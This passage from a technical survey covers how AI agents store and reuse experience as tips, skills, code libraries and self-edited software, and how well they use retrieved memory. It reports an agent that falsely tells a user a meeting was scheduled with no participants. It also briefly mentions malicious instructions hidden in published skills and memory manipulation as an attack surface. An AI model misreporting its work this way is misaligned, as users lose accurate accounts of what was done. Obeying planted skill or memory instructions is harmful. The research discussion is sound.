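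The graph helped only when the agent was shown just the nearby part. In a separate ALFWorld test with Gemini 3.5 Flash, success was 72.6% without a graph, 81.5% with advice based on the nearby part, and 54.5% with advice based on the whole graph. The agent given advice based on the nearby part finished in fewer steps than the agent without a graph, but used 55% more tokens.

A graph can also greatly reduce performance when its procedure does not suit the task. On 56 tasks from MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions through a long conversation, a graph designed by an expert cut success from 87.5% to 58.9%. A single round of revision without validation lowered it further, to 53.6%. Repeated revision with validation raised it to 92.9%, and a graph built from scratch in the same way reached 91.1%. Validation appears to matter more than a good starting point.

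### Where tips fail

When software changes, a tip that was once correct may cause an error or, worse, fail silently. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Experience Rot* with a simulated calendar, task list and mail client. In one case, an agent scheduled a meeting by putting the participants in a field called `attendees`. The service then renamed the field `guests`. On the next request, the agent used `attendees` again, although the tool's current description listed `guests`. The calendar ignored the unknown field and saved a meeting with no participants. The agent then told the user that the meeting was scheduled.

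Across six models, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks when the documentation left out what a value meant. Valid experience raised this to 100%, and outdated experience lowered it to 23%. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded 88–100% of the time, compared with 26–49% for those with outdated experience. Experienced agents searched the documentation before making a change in at most 6% of runs. The main tests kept the earlier task in the same conversation, but the problem also appeared with memory files, retrieved notes and stored skills.

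Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Having them read back the result of each change worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. When the researchers wrote the agents' history themselves and included one such check, the agents copied the check along with the call, which removed most of the damage. This suggests that adding a check to tips could improve them. For example, a tip for scheduling meetings could end with an instruction to open the saved event and confirm who is invited.

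An unsuitable tip does not always cause an error. In *Procedural Memory Under Change*, Cao (2026) gave a small model a shopping procedure that added up the cheapest item in each category, then set a task in which a discount made a different pair cheaper. The model found the cheaper pair every time. Three other mismatches between procedure and task also failed to produce the expected errors, though the trial had only 32 runs in all. The model had all the information it needed, but this can't fully explain the result, since Xu and colleagues' agents also had access to the new field name. The results may differ because the shopping task required a new calculation, while the calendar agents could copy their last call.

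A tip can also cover too much work and bring in steps that the new task does not need, which may be why ReMe's entries about single decisions did better. Or it may be as vague as a poor lesson. The IBM system deliberately writes a generic version of some tips, such as checking all prerequisites before starting. Procedures may also fail to transfer to other jobs. *Always-On Agents* cites a benchmark in which they often lost their value when an agent changed roles.

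Finally, an agent may follow a workflow when its preconditions do not hold. Wang, Mao and colleagues found that agents had trouble recognising when to depart from a workflow. The risk grows when the workflow becomes a program that runs without pausing. In their example, a flight-booking routine types "New York" into a form, and the site responds with a list of nearby airports. The routine cannot choose one because its steps were fixed before the list appeared.

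In the MultiChallenge tests, an intermediate version of the graph had an arrow that let the agent skip drafting a reply when it only had to evaluate something. When a user asked for a joke in the passive voice, the agent misjudged that this condition applied. Instead of writing one, it reported that an earlier reply had not used the passive consistently. After the system removed the arrow and added a warning, the agent told a joke.

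Such mistakes are hard to diagnose because stored procedures usually omit the evidence they were based on. *Learning to Remember* points out that a workflow may have succeeded only because of a shortcut peculiar to one benchmark, and that its steps won't show this. The survey recommends keeping versions of each procedure so that a developer can test it, retire it or return to an earlier one. The IBM system links tips to the attempts they came from, which similarly lets a developer see what the app looked like when the tip was written.

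## Turning experience into tools, skills and code repositories

An agent that follows the payments workflow still has to request each page, read it and notice when to stop, but a program can do all of this in one call. A tool, or skill, is a stored procedure, either code that an agent can call or a folder of written instructions, with scripts, that it can follow.

### The payments lesson as a function

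In the Python programming language, the lesson about pages could become this function, stored with a test:

```python
def all_transactions(app, year):
    """Return every transaction for the year, from every page."""
    found, page = [], 1
    while True:
        batch = app.transactions(year=year, page=page)
        if not batch:
            return found
        found += batch
        page += 1

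def test_all_transactions():
    for total, page_size in [(63, 20), (63, 5), (0, 20)]:
        app = FakeApp(total, page_size)
        assert all_transactions(app, 2026) == app.records
```

`FakeApp` is a stand-in that serves invented transactions in pages of a chosen size, so the software can test the function before storing it, without touching the user's account. The faulty rule that stopped at the first page with fewer than 20 items would fail the second case because it would return only five of the 63 transactions. If the same rule were stored as a written tip, it could stay in memory until it produced a wrong total.

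A test covers only the cases its writer thought of. If an agent wrongly assumes that every page holds 20 items, it may build that assumption into both the function and the stand-in used to test it. Reflexion's agent also wrote its own tests, and some incorrect programs passed them.

The function takes few tokens to use. The agent needs to see only its name and description, perhaps 30 tokens, and can then write:

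```python
sum(t.amount for t in all_transactions(app, 2026)
    if t.recipient in ("Ana", "Joe"))
```

Only the total enters the context window, whereas an agent following a tip would have to read all 63 transactions. Stored functions are also easy to combine. A function that finds the year's largest payment can call `all_transactions` instead of including its own code for reading pages. But a bug in `all_transactions` would affect every function that calls it.

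### Voyager and SkillWeaver

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an early agent of this kind for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar cycle to websites.

| Step | Voyager | SkillWeaver |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | GPT-4 suggests a task, given the agent's inventory, surroundings and past results | GPT-4o looks at a web page and suggests a short task that the library does not cover |
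| Write | GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function, with five related skills in view | The agent practises the task, and a model turns a successful attempt into a Python function |
| Run | The function runs in the game | The function runs in a browser, with test inputs from a model |
| Repair | GPT-4 revises the code using game messages, program errors and a critique, for up to four rounds | A model debugs the code using errors and test results |
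| Admit | A second copy of GPT-4 must judge the task complete | A model must judge the practice attempt successful |
| Index | Software files the function by the meaning of its description | A model picks relevant functions and drops those whose preconditions do not hold |
| Retire | No routine for removing skills | No routine for removing skills |

In one Minecraft example, a function for crafting a stone shovel failed, and the game reported that the agent needed two more sticks. GPT-4 then added a step that makes more sticks when there are too few. On a medical website, SkillWeaver's function for identifying a pill failed because several buttons matched "Search". The repaired version specifies the button more precisely, and a log inside the function records the problem.

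Wang and colleagues tested Voyager's library by putting the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and giving it four new tasks, such as making a compass. The agent succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it, so the library mainly reduced the number of prompting rounds needed. The average ranged from 18 to 21 rounds across the four tasks with the library, and from 26 to 36 without it. AutoGPT, a different agent, failed all 12 attempts without the library but succeeded in four with it.

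Voyager discovered 73% fewer distinct items without the second copy of GPT-4 that checked whether each task was complete. The checker also determined when the agent moved on to a new task, so faulty skills may not explain the whole loss.

SkillWeaver spent 160 rounds practising on each website before it received any test tasks. With the resulting functions, GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena rose from 22.6% to 29.8%. The success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, rose from 9.2% to 14.1% using functions that GPT-4o had written. On 57 tasks from four live websites, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%.

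Zheng and colleagues also compared these functions with the sites' official programming interfaces. The two performed about equally well on the forum and the shop, but the official interfaces did better on the map and code-hosting sites, where they were more extensive. An agent may also fail to use good functions properly. When asked to save a hamburger recipe, GPT-4o overlooked a function that would have found one. In another task it chose the right search function but got no results because it entered "chocolate chip, -nuts" on a site that did not support the minus sign.

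### Tools behind a standard interface

A function written for one agent may not work with another agent's software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) explains that a program called a server offers tools, and a client passes descriptions of them to the agent, which chooses one. The agent does not need to know how the tool works.

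Alita, an agent that Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with very few tools and builds more as it works. When a task requires something it cannot do, such as extracting the subtitles of a video, it looks for suitable open-source code, writes a script and runs it in an isolated environment. If the script works, Alita wraps it as an MCP server and keeps it for later tasks. Other agents can call it too. MCP specifies how to call a tool but does not ensure that the tool is correct, so a shared tool still needs tests.

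### Skill folders

Many useful procedures mix fixed steps with judgement, and a program handles only the fixed steps well. In October 2025 Anthropic published a format that allows for both. Each skill is a folder with written instructions in a file called `SKILL.md`, plus optional scripts and reference documents. According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), every major agent harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and files) now ships with skills of this kind.

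A folder for the payments app might look like this:

```
payments-totals/
    SKILL.md
    scripts/all_transactions.py
    tests/test_all_transactions.py
```

The instructions could explain how to recognise a refund or what to do when two people share a name, while the script reads the pages.

An agent loads a skill in stages. At the start of a session, the harness shows it only the name and a one-line description of each skill. If a description fits the task, the agent reads `SKILL.md`, and it opens or runs the other files only when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a typical `SKILL.md` has about 1,200 tokens. An agent with 50 such skills and 40-token descriptions would therefore start with 2,000 tokens of descriptions instead of 60,000 tokens of `SKILL.md` files. However, an agent may never open a skill whose description is vague.

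Li and colleagues counted about two million published skills, though some appear in more than one source. Anyone can publish a skill, including people who hide malicious instructions in it. Of the 767,430 skills the researchers downloaded, 59.9% contained only a `SKILL.md` file. Such a skill is a long procedural tip in a standard format, with no separate program that software could test before storing the skill.

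### How much human-written skills help

SkillsBench has 87 tasks from eight fields, including natural science, finance and office work. People wrote the skills, and an automatic test decides whether each attempt passes. Li and colleagues tried 18 combinations of model and harness, running every task three times with skills and three times without. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

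The largest gains came when a skill supplied a specialised method. In one task, agents had to identify flood risks from river data. Without a skill, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% when they had a skill that named the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose.

An ordinary collection of skills would probably help less. The benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter by quality. Even so, skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often by leading the agent to use an elaborate method when a simple one would do. The pass rate rose by about 20 points on tasks whose skills had short or medium-length instructions, but by only 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest instructions.

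Skills raised software engineering scores on SkillsBench by 11.6 points, less than in most other fields. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites SWE-Skills-Bench, a benchmark of software projects on which skills helped only a little and sometimes hurt by conflicting with the project's own conventions.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested skills written by the agent for three of the combinations, and all three did worse with those skills than with none.

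| Pass rate (%) | No skills | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agent wrote these skills from reading the task, not from experience, and was instructed not to solve the task itself. In a separate session, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills. The result therefore shows that a model gains nothing by writing down its existing knowledge, but it is little evidence of whether lessons from past attempts help.

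Part of the loss also came from the procedure. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues sampled, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. In one Claude Code run, the agent used up its attempt writing the skill before it had produced an answer. Some skills contained serious errors. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agents that followed it calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. Even this example is debatable, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to also accept millimetres.

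*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a milder result on an earlier version of SkillsBench, where agents with agent-written skills scored only 1.3 points below agents without skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that only 79 of the benchmark's current 87 tasks appeared in an earlier 86-task version, and that some of those 79 have new instructions or skills, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

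*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion on 75 SkillsBench tasks. Its agents, all using GPT-5.5, attempted each task, turned usable attempts into skills, and then tried the same task again five times. Codex's score rose from 44.8% to 47.5%, Claude Code's from 42.4% to 44.3%, and that of the paper's own agent, MUSE-Autoskill, from 47.0% to 53.4%. MUSE-Autoskill runs a skill's tests before admitting it, keeps notes on how each skill performs, merges overlapping skills, and removes those that keep failing or go unused.

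For 28 of the 75 tasks, MUSE-Autoskill had no usable attempt to learn from, and Lin and colleagues counted these tasks as failures. This did not lower its score, because it had also scored zero on them without skills. Its scores without skills were 46.95% on all 75 tasks and 74.92% on the 47 for which it later had a skill, and both equal about 35.2 tasks. The skills therefore made the agent more reliable at tasks it could sometimes do already, but the test could not show whether skills would help with the rest.

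MUSE-Autoskill's skills also helped Hermes, a different agent. On the 47 tasks, Hermes scored 59.0% without skills, 64.3% with human-written skills and 82.8% with MUSE-Autoskill's. The agent-written skills had an advantage in this comparison, because SkillsBench bars human authors from including a task's file names, special numbers or expected outputs, while a skill distilled from a successful attempt at the same task can easily contain them.

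On SkillLearnBench, which has 100 variants of 20 tasks, agent-written skills raised scores by only one to five points, compared with 29 or 30 for human-written ones. *FinSkillBench* (2026) similarly found that skills an agent writes and uses within one investment task usually do not help. It did not test whether they would help after several episodes of correction.

The two main studies are compatible, because Li and colleagues tested skills written before any attempt and Lin and colleagues tested skills written after one. Neither SkillsBench result shows whether a skill from one task helps with a new task of the same kind. SkillWeaver comes closer to showing this, since its agent practised on its own tasks and gained 7.2 points when it was tested on WebArena's.

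Skills do not always save tokens. MUSE-Autoskill used a median of 364,000 tokens to create a skill, which then cut the median for an attempt from 579,000 to 499,000. At that rate, a skill saves tokens overall only after about five uses. Codex's own skills more than halved the time an attempt took but nearly tripled the tokens it used, from 325,000 to 922,000.

### Reusing skills within a game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes an agent that saves short Python programs as it learns the rules, then runs them on later levels. Another model call, the Refiner, rereads the record of play and revises the saved programs, the notes and the agent's standing instructions. Each note has a confidence score from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule that play has repeatedly confirmed.

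Across the 25 public games, 62% of the agent's actions came from saved skills. The agent scored 20.5% and cost $774 to run, while Hermes, using the same model (Gemini 3.1 Pro), scored 8.3% and cost $5,674. Hermes wrote plenty of useful code, including programs that searched for solutions, but only 0.07% of its tool calls saved a skill or a memory.

Newer models score far higher on ARC-AGI-3, so the comparison between the two agents matters more than the scores. Hermes completed 70 levels and Continual Harness completed 64, but Hermes used about 15 times as many actions per completed level as a human player, compared with 1.5 times for Continual Harness. Some of this gap comes from the stopping rules. Continual Harness had to stop once it used more than five times the human number of actions on a level, so a slow success could not raise its average. Hermes could take up to 10,000 actions,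 which also made its runs more expensive.

Karten attributes the efficiency to skill reuse, but the comparison cannot confirm this because the two agents also differ in other ways. A better test would run Continual Harness with saving switched off. The result also covers only reuse between levels of the same game. Each game started with an empty store, so the experiment does not show that the skills would help in a later session.

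### Code that describes the environment

Separately written skills can make conflicting assumptions about the same app. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) addresses this with a shared code model of the environment. One part defines the environment's objects and how they behave, and the other contains short procedures that must use those definitions. After each episode, a model proposes changes to both parts, and the system saves them only if every procedure still runs.

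The agent reads this code but does not use it to act. After making pink glazed terracotta in PlanCraft, a crafting benchmark based on Minecraft, it saved the recipe for plain pink terracotta as a Python class, which defines a kind of object. A separate procedure uses the class to check whether every ingredient is in the right slot. For a new task, the agent sees a list of such classes and procedures and opens the code it needs.

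With GPT-4.1-mini, the system solved 49.6% of the 117 PlanCraft tasks, compared with 41.0% for an agent without memory. When it didn't check that every procedure runs, it solved 39.3%, so unchecked code was no better than no memory. On ALFWorld, the code model solved 41.7% of tasks, compared with 60.1% for ExpeL, which uses written lessons. The paper suggests that code helps most when a task depends on exact mechanisms, such as recipes, and that written lessons may be enough for household routines.

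Running the code shows that its parts fit together, but not that they describe the world correctly. In the calendar example, where the service renamed `attendees` to `guests`, every procedure would still run as long as the shared definition also used `attendees`. Once the agent notices the change and corrects the definition, any procedure that relies on the old name fails the check, so the agent can find and repair them all.

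### When to turn evidence into a skill

If an agent makes a skill from every success, it will save lucky accidents and steps that mattered only once. In *From Memory to Skills*, Tang and colleagues therefore require a procedure to earn promotion. Their system first looks for a pattern that recurs in several separate episodes and saves it as a provisional procedure. It then estimates the procedure's gain, which is roughly

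$$G = \bar{V}_{\text{with}} - \bar{V}_{\text{without}}$$

Here $\bar{V}_{\text{with}}$ is the average value of the steps linked to the procedure, and $\bar{V}_{\text{without}}$ is the average for comparable steps not linked to it. The value of each step comes from the final outcome of its episode and the agent's reflection on the step. The system promotes the procedure if the gain exceeds a threshold and recent episodes fit it without a major rewrite.

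For the payments app, this would mean waiting until the agent had read every page in several episodes with good results. Failures would help set the skill's limits, for example that the agent doesn't need it for a question about a transaction already on the screen. A further check discards any draft that cites missing evidence or uses a tool the agent had not used in those episodes.

After promotion, the system tracks each skill's reliability:

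$$\eta = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{uses} + 2}$$

A new skill starts with a reliability score of 1/2, and one that has worked in three of four uses scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Adding one to the successes and two to the uses keeps a single early failure from reducing the score to zero. User corrections also lower the score and can narrow the situations in which the skill applies. If the score falls too low, the system puts the skill on probation or archives it.

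On a benchmark covering five kinds of work, the full system scored between 8.6 and 17 points higher than an agent without memory. It matched or beat EvoSkill, which makes skills directly from attempts, in all five. Some of these differences amount to only a few tasks. In software engineering, the system solved 14 of 26 tasks, compared with 10 for the agent without memory. The system also retrieves past episodes and facts about the environment, so the results do not isolate the effect of the promotion rule.

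Tang and colleagues describe the gain as a rough signal, not a measure of the procedure's causal effect. If an agent uses a procedure mostly on easy tasks, the procedure's gain will look high. A direct test would run the same tasks with and without the procedure.

### When the agent's own code is the store

As stored functions accumulate and call one another, the library becomes a code repository, a project folder with a history of changes that lets a developer return to any earlier version. An agent's own software is also a repository, containing its standing instructions, its tools and the loop that runs the model. An agent that can program can therefore record what it learns by editing this software.

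Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a programming agent that does this. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark tests instead of proofs. The process works as follows:

1. Software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
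2. The agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its code.
4. The software tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones, because a change that does not help at first may lead to improvements later. The initial agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Over 80 rounds, with no change to the model's weights, the system added better editing tools, ways of handling long contexts and a form of peer review. Its score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a coding benchmark that covers several programming languages. Versions without the archive, or in which the original agent made all the changes, did worse. In each case the system was scored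 on the same benchmark that had guided its search, which could inflate the gains, though Zhang and colleagues report that the new features also helped with other models and benchmarks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine goes beyond memory in the sense used here because it rewrites the software around the model and the standing instructions in the policy $\pi$. In the notation of the agent loop, a saved skill leaves $\pi$ unchanged and reaches the model through $c_t$, the content retrieved for the current step. A skill such as `all_transactions` has no effect when the user asks what to have for dinner, whereas a new way of handling long contexts can affect any long task.

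Some systems fall between the two. Continual Harness saves skills but also edits its own standing instructions. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), adds tools to itself while working on a software problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) also distinguishes agents like Voyager, which never rewrite their own improvement process, from newer ones that do. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites only part of that process, because the rules for choosing agents from the archive stay fixed. Other systems redesign only their memory.

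Researchers can test a skill library by emptying it and running the same agent without it. But undoing the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes restores a different agent, with fewer tools and different instructions. Comparing the two agents shows that the new design is better, but not how much of the gain comes from lessons about particular tasks and how much from better general engineering.

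## Finding the right memory, and whether the agent uses it

An entry in the store helps only if it reaches the context window and the agent then acts on it. Either step can fail.

### Routes into the context window

The simplest method is to load an entry at the start of every session. Claude Code does this with `CLAUDE.md` files, where users write standing instructions, and with auto memory, where Claude keeps its own notes on things like build commands and debugging. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the auto memory index file.

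The limit exists because always-loaded text takes up room in every session, even when it is irrelevant to the user's request. By a rough estimate, 25 KB of English is 6,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation likewise recommends keeping only currently relevant information in the context window, since loading everything at once would overwhelm it. Claude also follows specific, concise instructions more consistently, according to the Claude Code documentation. Even then, Claude treats these files as context, not as enforced settings. To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, a user needs a hook, a program that runs before the agent uses a tool.

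A fixed selection of entries can easily leave out the right one. In *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, Lorica (2026) describes an agent that picked six entries before seeing each puzzle, so its selection included the right rule only 40 of the 154 times the store held it.

Most systems with a larger store select entries by similarity of meaning. The list of numbers that represents a text's meaning is a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the request's vector $q$ and an entry's vector $e$ line up:

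$$\cos(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\|q\| \, \|e\|}$$

The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, and the individual numbers have no obvious meaning. But suppose a vector has only three numbers, which measure how much a text concerns flatmates, payments and reading lists in an app.

| Text | Flatmates | Payments | Reading lists | Similarity to request |
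|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request: how much have I paid my flatmates this year? | 3 | 2 | 0 | |
| Entry: the flatmates take turns to pay the cleaner. | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Entry: before adding up transactions, request pages until one comes back empty. | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.18 |

For the entry about the cleaner, the calculation is $(3 \times 2 + 2 \times 2) / (\sqrt{13} \times \sqrt{8}) = 10/10.2$, or 0.98. A system that retrieves only one entry would choose this one, and the agent would probably stop at the first page again. The useless entry scores higher because it shares the request's subject, while the tip is about a step that isn't in the request. ReasoningBank avoids part of the problem by comparing the new request with past requests instead of with the lessons. It would then retrieve the tip when the user asks about her flatmates again, but perhaps not when she asks about taxi rides.

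A model can also choose the entries, as in one of the two retrieval methods the IBM researchers tried for tips. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) trains a separate selector that picks one stored correction or none. In its example, an agent searching a database for people aged at least 18 writes `age > 18`, which leaves out the 18-year-olds. The system stores the correction, `age >= 18`. The selector should choose it for the next "at least" request but not for a request about people strictly over 18, although the two requests look similar.

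Finally, the agent can search its memory itself, as in the log-based systems that Kumar favours, but it may not search if nothing looks wrong, as with the first page of transactions. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) combines two routes by giving agents short insights and letting them open the past runs that the insights came from.

Combining routes can also help an agent find facts. A Korean summary of Anthropic's experiments, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports a test with 25 questions about company documents. Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with a search tool and a wiki organised by topic, and 53% with search alone. The wiki made no clear difference on another task, where finding a single document was usually enough.

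### Tampering with memories

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on the memories they receive. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, they altered the memories and checked whether the agents' results changed. They call an agent "faithful" to its experience if changing the experience changes what the agent does.

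The study compares raw experience (whole episodes) with condensed experience (lessons and summaries). It tests 13 models and four memory systems on nine benchmarks, which include question answering, mathematics, household tasks and websites. ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and G-Memory supply both kinds of experience, while ReasoningBank supplies only lessons. All the systems serve a single agent except G-Memory, which serves a team.

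| Change | To episodes | To lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Delete the content but keep the heading | Delete the content but keep the heading |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | Not used |
| Corrupt | Not used | Damage key words |
| Irrelevant | Substitute episodes from unrelated tasks | Substitute general remarks, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Filler | Not used | Substitute meaningless symbols |

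The researchers also tried removing each kind of experience completely, including its heading.

Changing the episodes usually hurt performance badly. GPT-5.2's success rate on ALFWorld with G-Memory fell from 75.4% to 47.0% after the researchers shuffled the steps of the episodes the agents had collected. Qwen3-235B's fell from 78.4% to 47.8% when they replaced its reference episodes with ones from unrelated tasks, but only to 77.6% when they replaced its lessons with filler. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% on HotpotQA with ExpeL's normal memory, and between 47% and 56% with altered lessons. Larger Qwen3 models solved more tasks but were no more sensitive to changes in their lessons.

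The contrast was weaker on some knowledge tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, agents were about as sensitive to changes in episodes as to changes in lessons.

### When filler works as well as lessons

In a system that stores both episodes and lessons, the episodes might overshadow the lessons. ReasoningBank has no episodes, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing its lessons lowered the success rate on all four WebArena sites in the study. But replacing the lessons with damaged text, irrelevant remarks or meaningless symbols made little difference, and sometimes slightly improved the results. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

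Each site had between 106 and 187 tasks, so gaps of a few percentage points could be due to chance. But if the result holds, an agent should beat both an agent without memory and one whose memory contains filler before we conclude that it has learned from its experience.

The study proposes three causes, one of which is that the lessons are often vague or do not fit the task. The researchers looked at tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. In some, a lesson distracted the agent from the request. In others, the agent relied on a wrong assumption about the site or drew a conclusion too early. With Qwen3-32B on the shopping site, distraction accounted for 79% of these failures.

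In one case, a user asked how much she would get back for a cancelled order. The agent followed a lesson not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, and incorrectly reported $2,126.32. Without the lessons, it opened the details and correctly reported $365.42.

The second proposed cause is how models process their input. The researchers estimated how strongly each part of the input affected the output of Qwen3 models that used ExpeL. The lessons had little influence in any layer. Episodes had a moderate influence, and the current attempt dominated in the later layers.

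The third is that a model may already have enough knowledge to do the task. The researchers tested this with two sets of questions that require combining several facts. With its normal memory, Qwen3-32B scored 62% on one and 48% on the other. Altering the episodes or lessons in that memory changed neither score by more than five points.

### Ignored, or recognised as nonsense?

These experiments do not establish that agents ignore their lessons. In the paper's example of a corrupted lesson, tags that announce an error replace a few words, but most of the advice remains readable, so a model could easily infer the original meaning. A model's performance could also stay steady because it correctly disregards useless text, such as symbols and remarks about art.

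In the ReasoningBank result, however, agents given filler did better than agents without memory. If they had only discarded the filler, they should have done no better, so discarding nonsense cannot fully explain the result. Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit may come from the heading or from simply having a block of text there. The heading in ExpeL is an instruction to use the experience as a reference, which could make the model work more carefully even when the text below it is useless.

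The refund case also counts against the idea that agents ignore lessons, because the agent cited the lesson and followed it. An average success rate can hide this influence. If lessons make the agent succeed at ten tasks it would have failed and fail at ten it would have completed, 20 outcomes change but the average stays the same.

A better test would use lessons that are plausible but wrong. Models sometimes follow such lessons, as they did after unlucky failures in Nakayashiki's experiment. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) found that manipulating an agent's memory could significantly change its answers to multiple-choice questions. Useful content can matter even more, as when a SkillsBench skill named the right statistical method for identifying flood risks.

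The evidence suggests that agents use condensed memory when it is specific, credible and new to them. The tampering study mainly shows that many lessons lack these qualities, and that a higher score with memory does not prove that they have them.

The study tested its strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with only one of the four systems each. Two of the stronger models released since then, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, never switched to the worse tool after an unlucky failure in Nakayashiki's experiment. They may be better at judging lessons, or they may give lessons less weight. Repeating the ReasoningBank test with filler and with plausible wrong lessons would help distinguish these explanations.

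### Letting the agent ask

Most of the same researchers then studied when to supply memory to the agent. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared supplying it once at the start, at every step, or only when the agent requests it. In the last version, called ExpWeaver, the model writes a retrieval command while reasoning, and software fetches the relevant entries. ExpWeaver did best in nearly all the tests, which covered seven models and four memory systems.

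The researchers also let agents ask for memory but gave them nothing. Scores fell in all 12 combinations of two models, two memory systems and three benchmarks, by 1.3 to 8.0 points. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and ReasoningBank, success on ALFWorld fell from 91.8% to 86.6%, a loss of seven of the 134 tasks. Here the agent did benefit from the content of its lessons, perhaps because it had asked for them when it was uncertain. Supplying real memories at random steps usually worked worse than answering the agent's requests with nothing.

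GPT-5.2 almost never asked for memories, averaging 0.00 requests per task on each of the three benchmarks with ReasoningBank. Any advantage it gained from ExpWeaver therefore came from not being given memories it didn't want, rather than from using memories well. A model that relies on its own judgement like this would miss the tip about pages in the payments app, because it would see no reason to ask.

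### Training a model to use its memory

Instead of relying on instructions, a developer can train the model to consult its memory. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveR*, do this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that actions from successful attempts become more likely. A version of the paper appeared at ICML 2026 as *From Interactions to Principles*. EvolveR alternates between two phases:

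1. **Offline.** With its weights fixed, the model turns past attempts into short principles, such as gathering data on both items before answering a comparison question. The system merges duplicates and removes principles that have a poor record of success.
2. **Online.** The model attempts new questions. At each step it can search its principles, search an outside source of facts, or answer. Training then adjusts its weights.

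The model tries each question eight times, and training favours the attempts with above-average reward. The reward for a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = w_o R_{\text{outcome}}(\tau) + w_f R_{\text{format}}(\tau)$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards the model for reasoning and searching, and the weights $w_o$ and $w_f$ set how much each reward counts. The model therefore gets some reward for consulting its principles even when they do not help.

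On seven question-answering benchmarks, EvolveR averaged 38.2% with the small model Qwen2.5-3B and 41.7% with the 7B version. The strongest competing method, Search-R1, which also trains the model to use a search engine but has no store of principles, averaged 32.5% and 38.5%. When Wu and colleagues cut off the trained 3B model's access to its principles, its average fell to 34.0%, so about three-quarters of the 3B model's lead over Search-R1 depended on retrieval at test time.

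This is better evidence of use than a comparison with an untrained agent, but it doesn't show whether filler would work as well as the principles. Without retrieval, a model trained to search its memory may also do badly because its usual routine no longer works. One 1.5B model fell from 27.0% to 12.3%, below some methods that never had a memory. Replacing the principles with filler would show how much the trained model relies on their content.

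Vague principles remained a problem, but EvolveR's scoring helped find them. The researchers graded 100 principles by hand and found that 82% of the high-scoring ones were correct and specific enough to act on, compared with 26% of the low-scoring ones. Half of the low-scoring principles were correct but too vague.

Principles written by a stronger model did not always work better. A 0.5B model did better with principles written by GPT-4o-mini than with its own (22.0% versus 15.0%), but the 3B model did slightly better with its own (38.2% versus 37.0%). Wu and colleagues suggest that a capable enough model writes principles that suit its own way of reasoning.

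### Training experience into the weights

EvolveR still reads its principles from a store, but a developer can also train a model to behave as if it had read them. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when this training is repeated.

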